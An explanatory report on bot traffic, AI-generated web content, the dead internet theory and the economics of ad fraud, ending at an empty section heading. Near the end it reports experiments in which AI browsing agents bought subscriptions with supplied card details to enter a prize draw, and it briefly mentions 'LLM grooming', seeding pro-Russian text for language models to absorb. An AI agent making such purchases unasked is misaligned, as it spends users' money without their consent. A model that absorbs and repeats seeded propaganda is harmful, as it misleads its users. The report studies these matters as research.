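# Bots, AI-generated content and trust in the open web: the evidence and the advertising economics

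## How advertising pays for the open web, and what counts as a bot

The open web is the part of the internet that anyone can reach with a browser and a link, such as news sites, recipe blogs, forums and reference pages. It excludes apps and platforms that keep their contents behind a login. Most of the open web is free to readers. Advertisers pay for it because they expect a person to look at the page. But bots have always visited web pages too. A bot is any program that requests pages or posts content without a person doing each action. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, almost anyone has also been able to produce pages of fluent text at next to no cost. A program may now write a page, read it, or summarize it for someone who never opens it.

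### The exchange between sites, search engines and advertisers

For most sites, readers find new pages through a search engine. The engine runs a crawler, a bot that fetches pages in bulk by following links, and keeps copies in an index. When someone types a query, the engine ranks the pages in its index and shows links to them. Some people click through and see the ads on the page. The publisher (whoever runs the site) lets the engine copy its pages for free and in return gets readers, whose attention it sells to advertisers.

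Matthew Prince runs Cloudflare, a company whose network handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web. In Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day* (2025), he described a deal between Google and web publishers in which Google could copy their pages and would send them traffic in return. A publisher could then run ads, sell subscriptions, or enjoy having an audience. Google also provided tools for advertising. It bought the ad company DoubleClick, created AdSense so that small sites could carry ads, and bought Urchin, which became the audience-measuring tool Google Analytics.

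Nobody signed this deal, and about the only formal instrument a site owner has is robots.txt, a small text file that lists the pages crawlers should leave alone. A crawler's operator can ignore it. Publishers also have few alternatives to Google, which supplies about 88% of referral traffic (visits that arrive through a link on another site), according to *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear of Cloudflare. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking crawlers or charging them, so it gains when publishers conclude that the old deal has failed. This is a reason to be careful with its interpretation, but less so with its description of how the exchange used to work.

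### One ad impression, from page load to payment

Suppose someone searches for how to descale a kettle and clicks through to a home-repair blog. The blog is the publisher, and a kettle manufacturer is the advertiser.

1. The browser requests the page from the blog's server. The page arrives with empty slots in it and a piece of code for each slot.
2. The code contacts the blog's ad server, the software that decides what fills each slot. If the blog has sold the slot directly to some brand, that brand's ad goes in. Otherwise the ad server offers the slot to one or more ad exchanges.
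3. An ad exchange is an automated marketplace. It sends a description of the slot to the programs that buy on advertisers' behalf: the page's address, the size of the slot, the type of device, a rough location, and often an identifier that ties this browser to its earlier visits.
4. Each buying program estimates what a showing to this visitor is worth to its clients and returns a bid. All of this takes a fraction of a second, while the rest of the page is still loading.
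5. The highest bidder normally wins, and the browser displays the kettle ad. One showing of an ad is one impression.
6. A verification firm, which the advertiser hires, checks the impression. Its code travels with the ad and reports whether the ad was on screen, what page it appeared on, and whether the visitor behaved like a bot. (Such firms also screen some slots before the bidding.)
7. The money moves back down the chain. The manufacturer pays the company that runs the buying program, which pays the exchange, which pays the blog, and each keeps a fee. The blog usually waits weeks for its share, and can lose some of it if the exchange later finds invalid traffic, the industry's name for impressions and clicks that do not come from a genuinely interested person.

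The Association of National Advertisers (ANA), a US trade body, works with the technology company Fiducia to track where this money goes. In the second quarter of 2026, according to Fiducia's *ANA Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026), fees and other transaction costs took 27.2% of what advertisers spent. Another 45.1% went to impressions that passed all four of the benchmark's tests: the tools could measure the ad, it was viewable, no fraud was detected, and the site was not "made for advertising" (built mainly to hold ads). The remaining 28% or so went to impressions that failed at least one test, most often because the tools could not measure them. These advertisers volunteer their data and have reason to watch their spending, so the market as a whole may well do worse.

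No one sees the person at the keyboard during any of the seven steps. The exchange, the bidders and the verification firm all infer a reader from signals that a browser sends, and software can send the same signals. Osmonbekov (2026) writes in the Fortune article *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* that ad impressions and page-view counts rest on the assumption that the visitor is human.

Google operates at several of these steps and also sends readers to the sites. The federal government and seventeen states accused it of monopolizing three advertising technology markets (opinion in *United States v. Google LLC*, FindLaw). In September 2026 a federal judge ordered the company to rework its ad system but refused the breakup the government wanted, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026).

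### What one page earns

Publishers earn advertising money in three main ways. CPM, or cost per mille, is the price of a thousand impressions, which the advertiser pays whether or not anyone reacts. CPC, or cost per click, is the price of one click, so the advertiser pays nothing for an ad that no one clicks. An affiliate commission is a share of a sale. For example, a blog links to a kettle in an online shop using a code that identifies the blog, and the shop pays the blog a percentage if the visitor buys.

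ANA (2026) put the average CPM at $4.42 in the first quarter of 2026, down from $5.55 a quarter earlier. A small blog should expect to receive less, because these are the prices advertisers pay before fees and the benchmark includes ads on internet-connected televisions.

Here is a month's income for the kettle page. Every number in the table is invented for illustration.

| Income | Assumptions for 10,000 page views | Publisher receives |
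|---|---|---|
| Three slots sold by CPM | 30,000 impressions at a $5 CPM make $150; fees take 30% | $105 |
| One slot sold by CPC | 20 clicks, with 40 cents each reaching the publisher | $8 |
| Affiliate link | 100 readers visit the shop, 3 buy a $60 kettle, 5% commission | $9 |
| Total | | $122 |

That comes to 1.2 cents a view, which is why publishers care so much about volume. Lost readers and unfiltered bots do different kinds of damage. If a search engine answers the descaling question on its own results page and 4,000 of the 10,000 readers never click through, the page earns about $73, though it cost the publisher just as much to write. If all 10,000 views arrive but 4,000 come from bots that nobody filters out, the publisher still collects the full $105 for the CPM slots, and the advertisers lose the $60 they spent showing kettle ads to them.

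The payment methods also differ in how easily a program can trigger them. A simple script can load a page, and a slightly more complex one can click on an ad. Commission is harder to fake because the shop pays only after a sale, though a dishonest affiliate can still try to claim credit for a purchase that would have happened anyway.

### Kinds of bot

Whether a bot is a nuisance depends on its purpose. A search crawler copies pages for an index, which benefits the search engine and also benefits the publisher if the search engine sends readers back. A training crawler copies pages to train a language model, which benefits the model's developer, but the publisher gets nothing from the visit unless it has negotiated a license.

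OpenAI runs separate crawlers for search and training. It tells site owners that OAI-SearchBot finds pages to show in ChatGPT's search features, while GPTBot collects text that may be used for training. A site can allow one and block the other through robots.txt, but if it allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes. Google uses one crawler for search and for its AI products. Weiss and colleagues complain that publishers therefore cannot easily stay in Google's search results while keeping their content out of its AI features.

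Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* defines the crawl-to-refer ratio as the number of pages a company's bots fetch for each visit the company sends to a site. For Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot, the ratio was 38,000 in July 2025, down from 286,000 that January. Google's is about five. A training crawler cannot send visitors to sites, as PPC Land, a trade news site, points out, so its ratio keeps rising as it fetches more pages. A very high ratio mostly shows that a company does a lot of training and little search.

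Scrapers copy material such as a rival shop's prices, property listings or whole articles, which their operators use or resell. The line between a scraper and a training crawler is blurry, since both copy text and give the site nothing in return. Fraud bots instead load pages and click on ads so that someone collects the CPM or CPC. The Methbot scheme, which peaked in 2016, used fake pages under variants of famous publishers' names and had bots "watch" as many as 300 million video ads a day. The operators took money that advertisers thought was going to reputable sites.

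Automated social accounts post, like, follow and reply, more on platforms than on the open web. Some are openly automated and harmless, such as an account that posts earthquake alerts. Others pretend to be people, and their beneficiaries include sellers of followers, scammers and political operatives.

The newest kind is the AI agent, a program driven by a language model that browses, clicks or buys on a user's behalf. A simple version already runs when ChatGPT opens a web page to answer a user's question. OpenAI labels those visits ChatGPT-User and warns that robots.txt may not apply to them, because a person initiated them. Agents fit badly into the advertising industry's categories. An agent comparing kettles for someone who intends to buy one today is acting for the kind of customer advertisers want to reach, but no person sees the ad. The blog might still earn its affiliate commission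 if the agent follows the link and buys, but it stands to earn little from its CPM slots once advertisers can recognize agents.

### The dead internet theory

The suspicion that machines have displaced people online is older than ChatGPT. It took shape on small forums, and its best-known statement is a 2021 post titled "Dead Internet Theory" by a user named IlluminatiPirate, who assumed that bots had displaced people and concluded that the US government was using artificial intelligence to deceive the whole population.

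Tiffany (2021), in *The 'Dead-Internet Theory' Is Wrong but Feels True*, carried the idea to readers of The Atlantic magazine. She began with a pattern on Twitter: accounts with similar profile pictures kept posting small variations on "i hate texting", and the examples she gave drew from 16,000 to more than 48,000 likes each. Some users took this as evidence of bots. It might have been, but people also copy a joke that collects likes. Tiffany thought the theory wrong as a whole, yet The Week's *What is the dead internet theory?* quotes her as finding "a morsel of truth" in it. Which morsel depends on taking the theory apart, because it bundles together separate claims:

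- Most traffic on the web is automated.
- Most content on the web is machine-made.
- Somebody coordinates all this in order to manipulate people.

Researchers can measure both traffic and content, though imperfectly. Companies that carry web traffic can count and classify requests, and Cloudflare attributed 57.5% of requests for web pages in June 2026 to bots. To measure content, researchers can sample pages and run a detector, which is software that estimates whether a language model wrote the text. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* and classified roughly 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. Bot traffic and AI-generated content can grow independently, since a crawler can fetch a million pages without publishing anything, and one person with a chatbot can publish a thousand pages that only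 humans visit.

Neither number is much evidence for or against coordination. Osmonbekov's headline declares the dead internet theory right based on traffic counts, but the same article attributes 67.5% of AI-driven traffic to training crawlers, which don't persuade anyone. An account in The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society, describes the full conspiracy theory, in which the government shapes opinion and corporations push products, and concludes that it is not true, "at least not yet".

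One version of the theory requires a profit motive but no conspiracy. *The Dead Internet Theory* (2025), a survey of artificial activity on social media, describes a loop in which platforms use bots to amplify interactions, the extra activity keeps people on the site longer, and they see more ads. This is still an accusation against particular companies, and a count of bots could not prove it, because outsiders also run bots on the same platforms for their own reasons.

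Evidence of coordination comes from patterns of activity rather than from a count of bots. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that comments on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, were concentrated in a few hyperactive accounts to a degree that no organic network shows, and that a 12-second gap in the timing pointed to a bot farm under human control. Coordinated campaigns exist on the open web as well. In a January 2026 article summarized by his university, UNLV, the computer scientist Hal Berghel singles out the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites. He connects it with synthetic fake news and with "LLM grooming", which means publishing text so that language models will absorb it.

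Identifying one such network does not show who is behind everything else. Dolezal and colleagues think that economic incentives, rather than coordinated intent, explain most of the spread of AI text. They base this on other people's research, because they measured how much AI text there is and not why people published it.

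## How bot traffic is counted, and what the counts show

The dead internet theory's claims about traffic should be easier to test than the rest of it, because servers log every request, but no one has all the logs. The published counts come from security firms that screen visitors for their clients and from content delivery networks such as Cloudflare, which keep copies of a site's files on servers around the world and answer visitors on the site's behalf. Each company sees only its own customers' traffic. It counts requests, each of which is a message asking a server for one file, with no proof of who or what sent it.

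### Labeling a request

A network company can start with the user-agent string, a line of text in which a visitor's software normally identifies itself. Well-behaved crawlers use it to give names such as Googlebot or GPTBot, but any software can give a false name. In a check described in HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026), a significant portion of the requests that claimed to come from ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity bots came from other networks. Cloudflare therefore calls a bot "verified" only if its network address or a cryptographic signature supports the name, according to Belson's *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (2025). The larger error arises because most bots pass themselves off as ordinary browsers. In June 2026, 78.6% of the traffic that Cloudflare classed as automated claimed to be Chrome, according to TechnologyChecker's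 *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), a vendor's page that takes its data from Radar, Cloudflare's public data service.

The network address is harder to fake. Few people browse from a data center, so a request from a rented server looks suspicious. A quarter of the bot traffic that Cloudflare saw in 2025 came from Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Bots made up 76.6% of requests from Singapore, which has many data centers, compared with 11.8% from Mexico. Checking the address can wrongly flag people who use a VPN, a service that relays their traffic through its own servers. It can also miss bots that relay their requests through home connections.

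The next signal is the fingerprint, the combination of small technical details that distinguishes one browser or tool from another. According to Cloudflare's *Bot detection engines*, the company compares every request with a database of known malicious fingerprints. It can also add an invisible script to the page to detect headless browsers, which run without a screen under a program's control. A confident match gets a score of 1, the lowest on Cloudflare's scale. But the database covers only tools that Cloudflare already knows, and a person with an unusual browser setup may resemble one of them.

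Most detections come from a fourth check, which looks at behavior. Cloudflare trains a machine-learning model on request headers, browser signals and the pattern of a visitor's session. The model estimates the probability that the visitor is human and turns it into a score from 1 to 99. A cookie links each visitor's requests so that a single odd click does not determine the score. Osmonbekov writes that agentic browsers that mimic human behavior routinely get past the filters.

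Radar then divides the scale into two categories. Cloudflare's *Glossary* defines a score of 29 or lower as a bot and 30 or higher as a person, so every doubtful case is counted as one or the other. The errors could be large enough to matter. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study in which detection systems wrongly flagged real traffic, with "soft block" rates of 7% to 15% (a soft block is typically a hurdle such as a CAPTCHA, short of outright refusal). If Cloudflare misjudged human requests at the lower of those rates and missed no bots, a web split evenly between people and bots would be measured as 53.5% bots. Missed bots would lower the figure by an unknown amount.

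The measured bot share can also change without a change in actual traffic. On September 24, 2026, the bot share on Radar rose by about two points worldwide, with increases the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker suspects a change in classification, which seems right because traffic in unrelated countries rarely shifts suddenly on the same day.

Still, the labels separate two different populations. Over nine weeks in the summer of 2026, the phone share of traffic labeled human rose by about five percentage points every weekend, as one would expect when people are away from their work computers. The phone share of traffic labeled automated barely changed. This is good evidence that the sorting works in bulk, but little evidence about how well it handles borderline cases.

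### The main counts side by side

PPC Land's *Bots now outnumber humans on the web* (2026) reports the best-known figure, that bots made 57.4% of requests for HTML files, which hold a page's text and structure, on Cloudflare's network in the week to June 5, 2026. In Cloudflare's own account, Weiss and colleagues give the share only as "more than 50%". The figures of 57.5% and 57.6% that appear elsewhere seem to be readings of the same live chart on other days.

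Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026), from a security company, puts bots at 53% of web traffic in 2025, up from 51% in 2024. *AI, Bots, and the Agentic Future of the Web* (2026), from Cloudflare's competitor Fastly, puts them at 49% of requests in January 2026. HUMAN Security's report focuses on growth, but a company executive said that about half the traffic it sees is automated, according to MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026).

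| Count | Unit | Period | Bot share | Whose traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, from PPC Land | Requests for HTML pages | Week to June 5, 2026 | 57.4% | Sites on Cloudflare's network |
| Cloudflare, from TechnologyChecker | All requests | April to June 2026 | 33.2% | Sites on Cloudflare's network |
| Imperva | "Web traffic" | 2025 | 53% | Applications Imperva defends |
| Fastly | All requests | January 2026 | 49% | Customers of Fastly's security products |
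| HUMAN Security, from MediaPost | "Online traffic" | 2025 | About 50% | Some of HUMAN Security's customers |

The first two rows describe the same network in the same season, but their figures differ because they use different units. Radar's default chart leaves out API calls (requests in which one program asks another for data), images, scripts and fonts. As a share of all requests, bots rose from 30.1% in the third quarter of 2025 to 35.5% in the third quarter of 2026. Mixing the two units makes the rise look like a near doubling. In September 2025, FlowingData's *Bots account for almost a third of web traffic* (2025) quoted Cloudflare's figure of about 30%, and nine months later headlines reported 57%.

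Fastly reported that bots made up 29% of traffic in the third quarter of 2025 and 49% in January. This rise is more likely to reflect a change in Fastly's customers or method than a change in the web, because the bot share of all requests on Cloudflare's much larger network stayed at about 30% over the same months.

HUMAN Security's most quoted figure is that traffic from AI agents grew 7,851% in a year. That is roughly an eighty-fold increase, though the company notes that it started from a very low base. In December 2025 agents accounted for 1.7% of AI-driven traffic, which is only part of automated traffic. (The executive told MediaPost that agents were about 2% of the traffic the company observed, which may be the same figure mistakenly given as a share of all traffic.) The company's broader growth rates are more useful. Automated traffic grew by 23.5% in 2025 and human traffic by 3.1%.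 At those rates, if traffic were evenly split between bots and humans at the start of the year, bots would account for about 54.5% of it by the end.

All four companies sell bot protection or tools for managing bots. That is not enough reason to dismiss their counts, but it affects whose traffic they observe, because a company that buys bot protection is likely to have a bot problem. It also affects the terms they use. Fastly calls 99% of bot requests "unwanted", which includes malicious scanners but also common automation that Fastly cannot verify, such as API clients. The figure reflects how few bots can prove their identity and is a poor guide to how many do harm.

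### What the Cloudflare total consists of

AI crawlers make only a small share of bot requests on Cloudflare's network. In 2025, according to PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic* (2025), people made 43.5% of requests for HTML pages, non-AI bots 47.9%, the dual-purpose Googlebot 4.5%, and all other AI bots 4.2%. Bots therefore made about 56.5% of these requests on average that year, less than a percentage point below their 57.4% share in June 2026.

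Cloudflare can identify only some of this bot traffic. In 2025, Googlebot made up about 28% of verified bot traffic and 4.5% of HTML requests, which would put all verified bots at roughly 16% of HTML requests. This estimate is rough because the two percentages may not cover the same kinds of request. On that estimate, about 40% of HTML requests came from unverified bots, which would include scrapers, vulnerability scanners and home-made scripts.

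In the four weeks to June 22, 2026, search-engine crawlers made 26.8% of requests from verified bots, and AI crawlers made 17.7%. Tools that check how sites rank in search made 12.5%, and AI assistants opening pages for their users made 9%. The rest included advertising bots and programs that build link previews.

The 50.6% for training crawlers can't be compared with these figures because it is a share of AI crawler requests, which Radar sorts by purpose. PPC Land took it from Loganix, a marketing company, and presented it as a share of all traffic. But the same breakdown gives search crawlers 10.7%, and the two add up to 61.3%, more than the 57.4% for all bots. Weiss and colleagues put training at 52% of requests from crawlers that Cloudflare identifies by purpose in June 2026, and mixed-purpose crawlers at over 36%. TechnologyChecker got 52.3% for training and 10.1% for search from Radar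 that month, close to the Loganix figures.

So training crawlers did about half of AI crawling. If AI bots had kept their 2025 share of 4.2% of page requests, training crawlers would account for about 2% of all page requests, or a little over 4% if Googlebot is included among the AI bots. The June 2026 share may be higher, but it cannot be close to half of the web's traffic. The purpose labels also change. Cloudflare later moved some crawling from "search" to "training", and the search share for the same June weeks fell from 10.1% to 4.9%.

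### Whether June 2026 was a first

On June 3, 2026, Matthew Prince of Cloudflare posted that bots had passed human traffic "for the first time in the Internet's history", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Bots have now passed human traffic online* (2026). Cloudflare's own data contradict this. Belson reports that at the start of 2025 non-AI bots alone made half of all requests for HTML pages, seven percentage points more than people made. The bots' lead reached 25 points in the first days of June 2025, so people made at most 37.5% of requests then, less than the 42.6% they made in the week of the supposed crossover. The gap narrowed in the autumn, but people still made only 47% of requests on December 2.

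In *The Great Divergence*, which uses Radar data but appears outside Cloudflare's site, Weiss (2026) reports that bots made more than 50% of HTML requests from January to March 2026, and also calls that a first. This counts against a weaker version of Prince's claim, which could hold if people had regained the majority over the winter.

Imperva's series puts the crossover earlier, in 2024, when automated traffic reached 51%. The company described this as the first time in a decade that automated traffic had exceeded human traffic, which implies that bots had been ahead before. (Osmonbekov reports that Thales dates the crossover to 2023.) Imperva's sample differs from Cloudflare's, so neither company can settle the date for the web as a whole, but neither set of figures supports "first in history". IBM's *The web's top user?* (2026) summarizes a company podcast in which Rynne Whitnah, a technical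 lead at IBM, said that bots have outnumbered humans "for quite a long time".

Prince blamed the growth of agents, but the evidence for that is thinner. Requests that AI companies' bots made on a user's behalf were only 2.6% of AI crawling in June 2026. An agent that drives an ordinary browser may not be counted in that category, so agents could account for more of the total than the labels show.

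### Requests and people

Even an accurate count of requests is a poor measure of an audience. Suppose the kettle blog receives 1,000 page requests in a day, split between humans and bots in about the same proportions as on Cloudflare's network in June 2026. The other numbers here are invented. The blog has 215 human visitors, who open two pages each and spend a minute on each page. Five bots make the other 570 requests: a training crawler fetches 300 pages, a search crawler 120, a search-ranking tool 80, a scraper 50 and a link-preview program 20. Each page has three ad slots and comes with 19 other files, such as images and scripts. Four of the bots fetch only the page itself, but the scraper runs a full browser, which loads everything, including the ads.

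| Measure | People | Bots | Bot share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for pages | 430 | 570 | 57% |
| Requests for all files | 8,600 | 1,520 | 15% |
| Visitors | 215 | 5 | 2% |
| Minutes of reading | 430 | 0 | 0% |
| Ads loaded | 1,290 | 150 | 10% |

The second row shows why bots' share falls when a company counts every file. The real network-wide figure was 33%, compared with 15% in the example, presumably in part because programs also make many API calls. The last row depends almost entirely on one bot. If the training crawler also ran a full browser, it would load 900 ads, and the bots' share would rise to 45% without any extra page requests. Advertisers therefore need to know which bots load ads and whether anyone filters them out, which a traffic total does not show.

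The counts miss some human page views. Whitnah points out that Google stores copies of some pages and serves them to readers itself, which probably lowers the human share. Some bot requests begin with a person. Sandi Besen, also of IBM, gives the example of a research agent that runs about 20 searches to answer one question. If the agent opened one page per search, the sites would log 20 automated requests for one person's question, and that person might never see any of the pages or the ads on them.

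## Advertisements shown to machines

A bot can load ads without anyone intending fraud. The scraper on the kettle blog set off an auction for every ad slot because it ran a full browser. At the $5 CPM used earlier, its 150 ads cost advertisers 75 cents, and the blog received a little over 50 cents of that. A fraudster does the same thing on purpose by sending bots to a site he owns.

### Where the filters sit

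The industry can catch the scraper at two points. Before the auction, the exchange can withhold the slot and the buying programs can decline to bid. IAB Tech Lab, the trade group that publishes the protocol for automated ad auctions, recommends both steps for known bots but does not require them. After the ad has loaded, a verification firm can examine the visit and remove the impression from the count the advertiser pays for. The Media Rating Council (MRC), a US body that accredits ad measurement, requires firms to filter after the ad loads but not before. According to PPC Land's *Invalid traffic*, the MRC worries that instant blocking shows fraudsters which of their bots failed, so they can keep adjusting until one gets through.

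The Media Rating Council's *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020) separates general invalid traffic, which firms can find with lists and simple checks, from sophisticated invalid traffic, which takes deeper analysis to detect. A declared bot, which gives its real name in the user-agent string, counts as general invalid traffic. IAB Tech Lab publishes a list of these names, and the Council also tells firms to filter Amazon, Google and Microsoft data-center addresses that consistently produce invalid traffic. A bot disguised as an ordinary browser usually counts as sophisticated invalid traffic. Accredited firms must filter general invalid traffic, but accreditation for detecting the sophisticated kind is optional.

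If every filter misses the bot, the advertiser pays and everyone who handled the sale collects a share. Honest publishers lose too, because money spent on fake views is not available for real ones. If a filter catches the bot late, someone has to recover the money. *Google Issuing Refunds for Ads Seen Only by Robots* (Morris, 2017) reports that Google gave refunds to hundreds of ad buyers in 2017, but these covered only 7% to 10% of what the buyers had spent on fraudulent traffic, because site owners and middlemen already had the rest. Google now says that it does not charge for invalid traffic and that it credits what it detects later "where appropriate and possible". *We're introducing a new transparency tool for invalid traffic in Google Ads* (Sharma, 2026) announced that advertisers could see both the amount not charged and the amount credited from November 2026.

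### The Adalytics study

Anyone who tests bot detection needs to know which visitors really are bots. Adalytics, a firm that analyzes ad campaigns for brands, solved this by using records that came only from bots. Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*, published in March 2025, draws on three sources:

- HTTP Archive, a project that studies how web pages are built, visits millions of pages a month from Google's data centers. Its bot declares itself, and its name has been on the industry list since 2013.
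- URLScan.io, a security service, opens suspicious pages and often gives the name of an ordinary browser.
- A crawling company that asked for anonymity visits about seven million sites a month, also under the name of an ordinary browser and sometimes through home connections.

The records cover more than seven years and two million websites. They preserve the network traffic from each page load, including the code of the ads. Adalytics used this code to work out which exchange and which buying program had handled an ad. Some ads also carried an encoded list of services. Adalytics decoded the list in a US Navy ad that a URLScan bot received on msn.com in June 2023 and found the entry "charge-allDoubleVerifyBotAvoidance". The Navy was apparently paying for bot avoidance by DoubleVerify, one of the largest verification firms, when the bot received its ad.

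Adalytics found ads from thousands of brands in the bots' records, including ads shown to the declared bot in Google's own data centers. It also checked a tool that Integral Ad Science (IAS), another large verification firm, provides to publishers. The tool returns a verdict on each visitor, which the bots recorded. It labeled URLScan's bot as valid traffic 77% of the time and HTTP Archive's declared bot 16% of the time (the study's summary gives 17%). On the Washington Post's site, it labeled the declared bot as valid in 22 of 32 monthly visits. During one URLScan visit to a Swiss news site, the tool returned 40 "bot" verdicts and 17 "human" ones.

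Ads sometimes loaded even after a detection tool had correctly identified the visitor as a bot. On Tripadvisor's Singapore site, for example, an Air New Zealand ad loaded after the IAS tool had flagged the visitor. Adalytics does not assign blame for individual ads, because one firm may identify a bot correctly and another may ignore the warning.

The study shows that the filters failed to stop bots that any firm could have found on a list. It does not show how often this happens, and Adalytics does not estimate the total. The evidence on payment is weaker. Adalytics says that logs and invoices from some of its clients suggest those clients paid for ads shown to declared bots, but the documents are private, and the published results rest entirely on public data.

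Publishers can block declared bots, and some do. Reuters and The Wall Street Journal turned away a browser that used the HTTP Archive bot's name. So did sites run by the Arena Group, a media company that told Adalytics that bots typically account for 25% to 30% of its visits.

### The replies

DoubleVerify (2025) replied that advertisers do not necessarily pay for ads shown to bots. It said it had correctly identified the bot in every example it received before publication and had removed those impressions from its clients' billable counts. It also said that known declared bots appear on fewer than 0.03% of impressions when its filter is on before the auction. It objected that URLScan's bot does not declare itself, and quoted URLScan's chief executive saying so. This is a fair reason not to treat the 77% figure as a failure to spot an obvious bot, but it does not explain the results for HTTP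 Archive.

DoubleVerify also conceded that some buying platforms do not let it check the user-agent string before the auction. AdExchanger's *Verification Providers Missed Easy-To-Spot Bots, Says Adalytics. What Went Wrong?* collected other possible explanations from people in the industry. Verification firms may check only a sample of impressions, rely on old lists of network addresses, or hesitate to block data centers for fear of excluding people who use a VPN. A bot-detection expert told AdExchanger that missing the same bot for three years was "a detection failure" that none of these reasons explained.

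IAS defended its approach, and the MRC called the findings "sensational" and unsupported by its audits, according to MediaPost's *He Said, She Said, Bot Said*. A few months later, in answer to a different question, a Google spokesperson told AdExchanger that someone who buys 1,000 impressions might see three flagged as invalid, would not pay for them, and would still get 1,000 valid ones (*Google Doesn’t Expect Online Bot Traffic To Double By Mid-July*). The invalid count includes only the bots that Google catches.

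DoubleVerify sued Adalytics for defamation and false advertising. Adalytics argued in court that DoubleVerify does not dispute the report's core finding that ads from DoubleVerify's clients reached bots (MediaPost's *Adalytics To Judge* quotes the filing). In April 2026 a federal judge in Maryland let the claims proceed, according to MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Can Proceed With Suit Against Adalytics, Judge Rules*. The ruling does not decide whether the report was accurate. The two sides mostly disagree about billing, and matching the bots' records against advertisers' final invoices, after credits, would resolve much of that dispute.

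### What ad fraud costs

Courts have established the facts of a few schemes. The operators of Methbot, the fake-video scheme described earlier, rented more than 1,900 servers in data centers and passed off their pages as belonging to over 5,000 real domains. Their software imitated human mouse movements, and they collected payment through their own ad network. In 2021 a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted the leader, Aleksandr Zhukov, of wire fraud and money laundering. The judge sentenced him to ten years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $3.8 million. The Justice Department put the scheme's takings at more than $7 million over about two years. White Ops, the security firm that exposed Methbot and later became HUMAN Security, had estimated them at $3 million to $5 million a day.

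Prosecutors count only what they can trace, so the true figure may be well above $7 million. Still, when estimates differ this much for one closely studied scheme, there is reason to be cautious about industry totals, which also vary widely. The World Federation of Advertisers, a trade group, predicted that worldwide losses to ad fraud would exceed $50 billion by 2025. Hoffman's *Nobody Learns Anything* reports that Juniper Research, a market research firm, put them at over $100 billion for that year. DoubleVerify calls ad fraud a $70 billion problem in the United States alone, while Fraudlogix's *The State Of Ad Fraud 2026* (2026) estimates that $37 billion of US spending is "at risk".

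A common way to estimate spending on invalid traffic is to multiply the share of traffic that looks invalid by the money advertisers spend. Fraudlogix, which sells fraud detection, found that 20.64% of 105.7 billion impressions were invalid. If it calculated its $37 billion estimate this way, it assumed about $179 billion of US spending. DoubleVerify reported in July 2026 that fraud and sophisticated invalid traffic made up 0.6% of what it measured in North America. With the same $179 billion, that rate gives about $1.1 billion, less than a thirtieth as much. DoubleVerify's clients pay for protection, so their rate should be lower than the market's. Fraudlogix's rate is worldwide, and the traffic it measures may be worse than the market's.

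The multiplication also assumes that an invalid impression costs as much as a valid one and that advertisers get no credit for it, which would make the result too high. Undetected bots have the opposite effect. Definitions also differ. Some totals include ads that never ran, and counts of general invalid traffic include harmless crawlers.

The ANA and White Ops were more open about their sample in an older study. They measured 5.5 billion impressions from 36 companies in 2014 and projected that bots would cost advertisers $6.3 billion worldwide the next year. Even so, they extrapolated that global figure from the campaigns of members of a US trade body. Forecasts are less reliable. The ANA cited a 2019 Juniper study that estimated losses at $51 million a day, or about $19 billion a year, and forecast $100 billion a year by 2023, which would have required a fivefold rise in four years.

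### What AI agents do with ads

Since an AI agent may be shopping for a real buyer, it matters what agents do when they meet ads. Two experiments tested this.

For *Machine-Readable Ads*, Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025) built a working copy of an Austrian newspaper's website, with banners, pop-ups, subscription offers and a paywall. They gave AI agents ten tasks, such as finding discount codes or signing up for a subscription. Agents based on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which read a page mainly through its code, each did every task ten times, for a total of 300 runs. The researchers also tested OpenAI's Operator, which works from an image of the screen.

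Four of the tasks led to the subscription page. In 120 runs of these tasks, the three code-reading agents clicked a strip at the bottom of the screen 79 times, clicked a "Subscribe" link in the page header 40 times, and typed the address once. None clicked the side banners, which led to the same page. When the researchers put a button written in the page's code on both side banners, the agents clicked the left one every time, but they ignored banners that were only clickable pictures. Operator used the header link in all 30 of its runs.

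The agents were also careless with money. When a prize draw required a purchase, GPT-4o and Claude bought a subscription in every run and Gemini did in 70% of them, using fictitious card details they had been given. Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the exact rates are out of date. The agents clicked ads that helped with their assigned task, so the results are weak evidence about whether they would click unrelated ads.

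*When Bots Browse* (2026) studied assistants that read a page and report back to the user. It placed product references and links in three live articles, using fifteen formats ranging from hidden markup to visible text. In the main test of ten agents, twelve of the formats appeared in no agent's report. The other three, all ways of labeling facts in a page's code, each appeared in five agents' reports, all from Claude or ChatGPT. Five agents missed even a plain recommendation in the article's text. Nine missed a sponsored paragraph that appeared only after a browser had run the page's code, which is how most ads load.

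The preprint's data do not support its conclusion that 80% to 90% of the web's commercial inventory is invisible to agents. The estimate seems to come from 170 agent-format pairs, 87.6% of which produced no mention of the product. This counts each format equally, including hidden markup that advertisers do not buy as ad space. The result for the sponsored paragraph is more relevant, though it comes from only ten agents, several of them versions of the same product.

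The results also depended on the prompt and the product. One agent reported nothing when asked neutrally but reported four formats when the prompt mentioned commercial content. In an additional test, Google's Gemini reported every planted link, while Google's AI Mode reported none on the same pages with the same prompts.

### Whether advertisers should pay for an agent's visit

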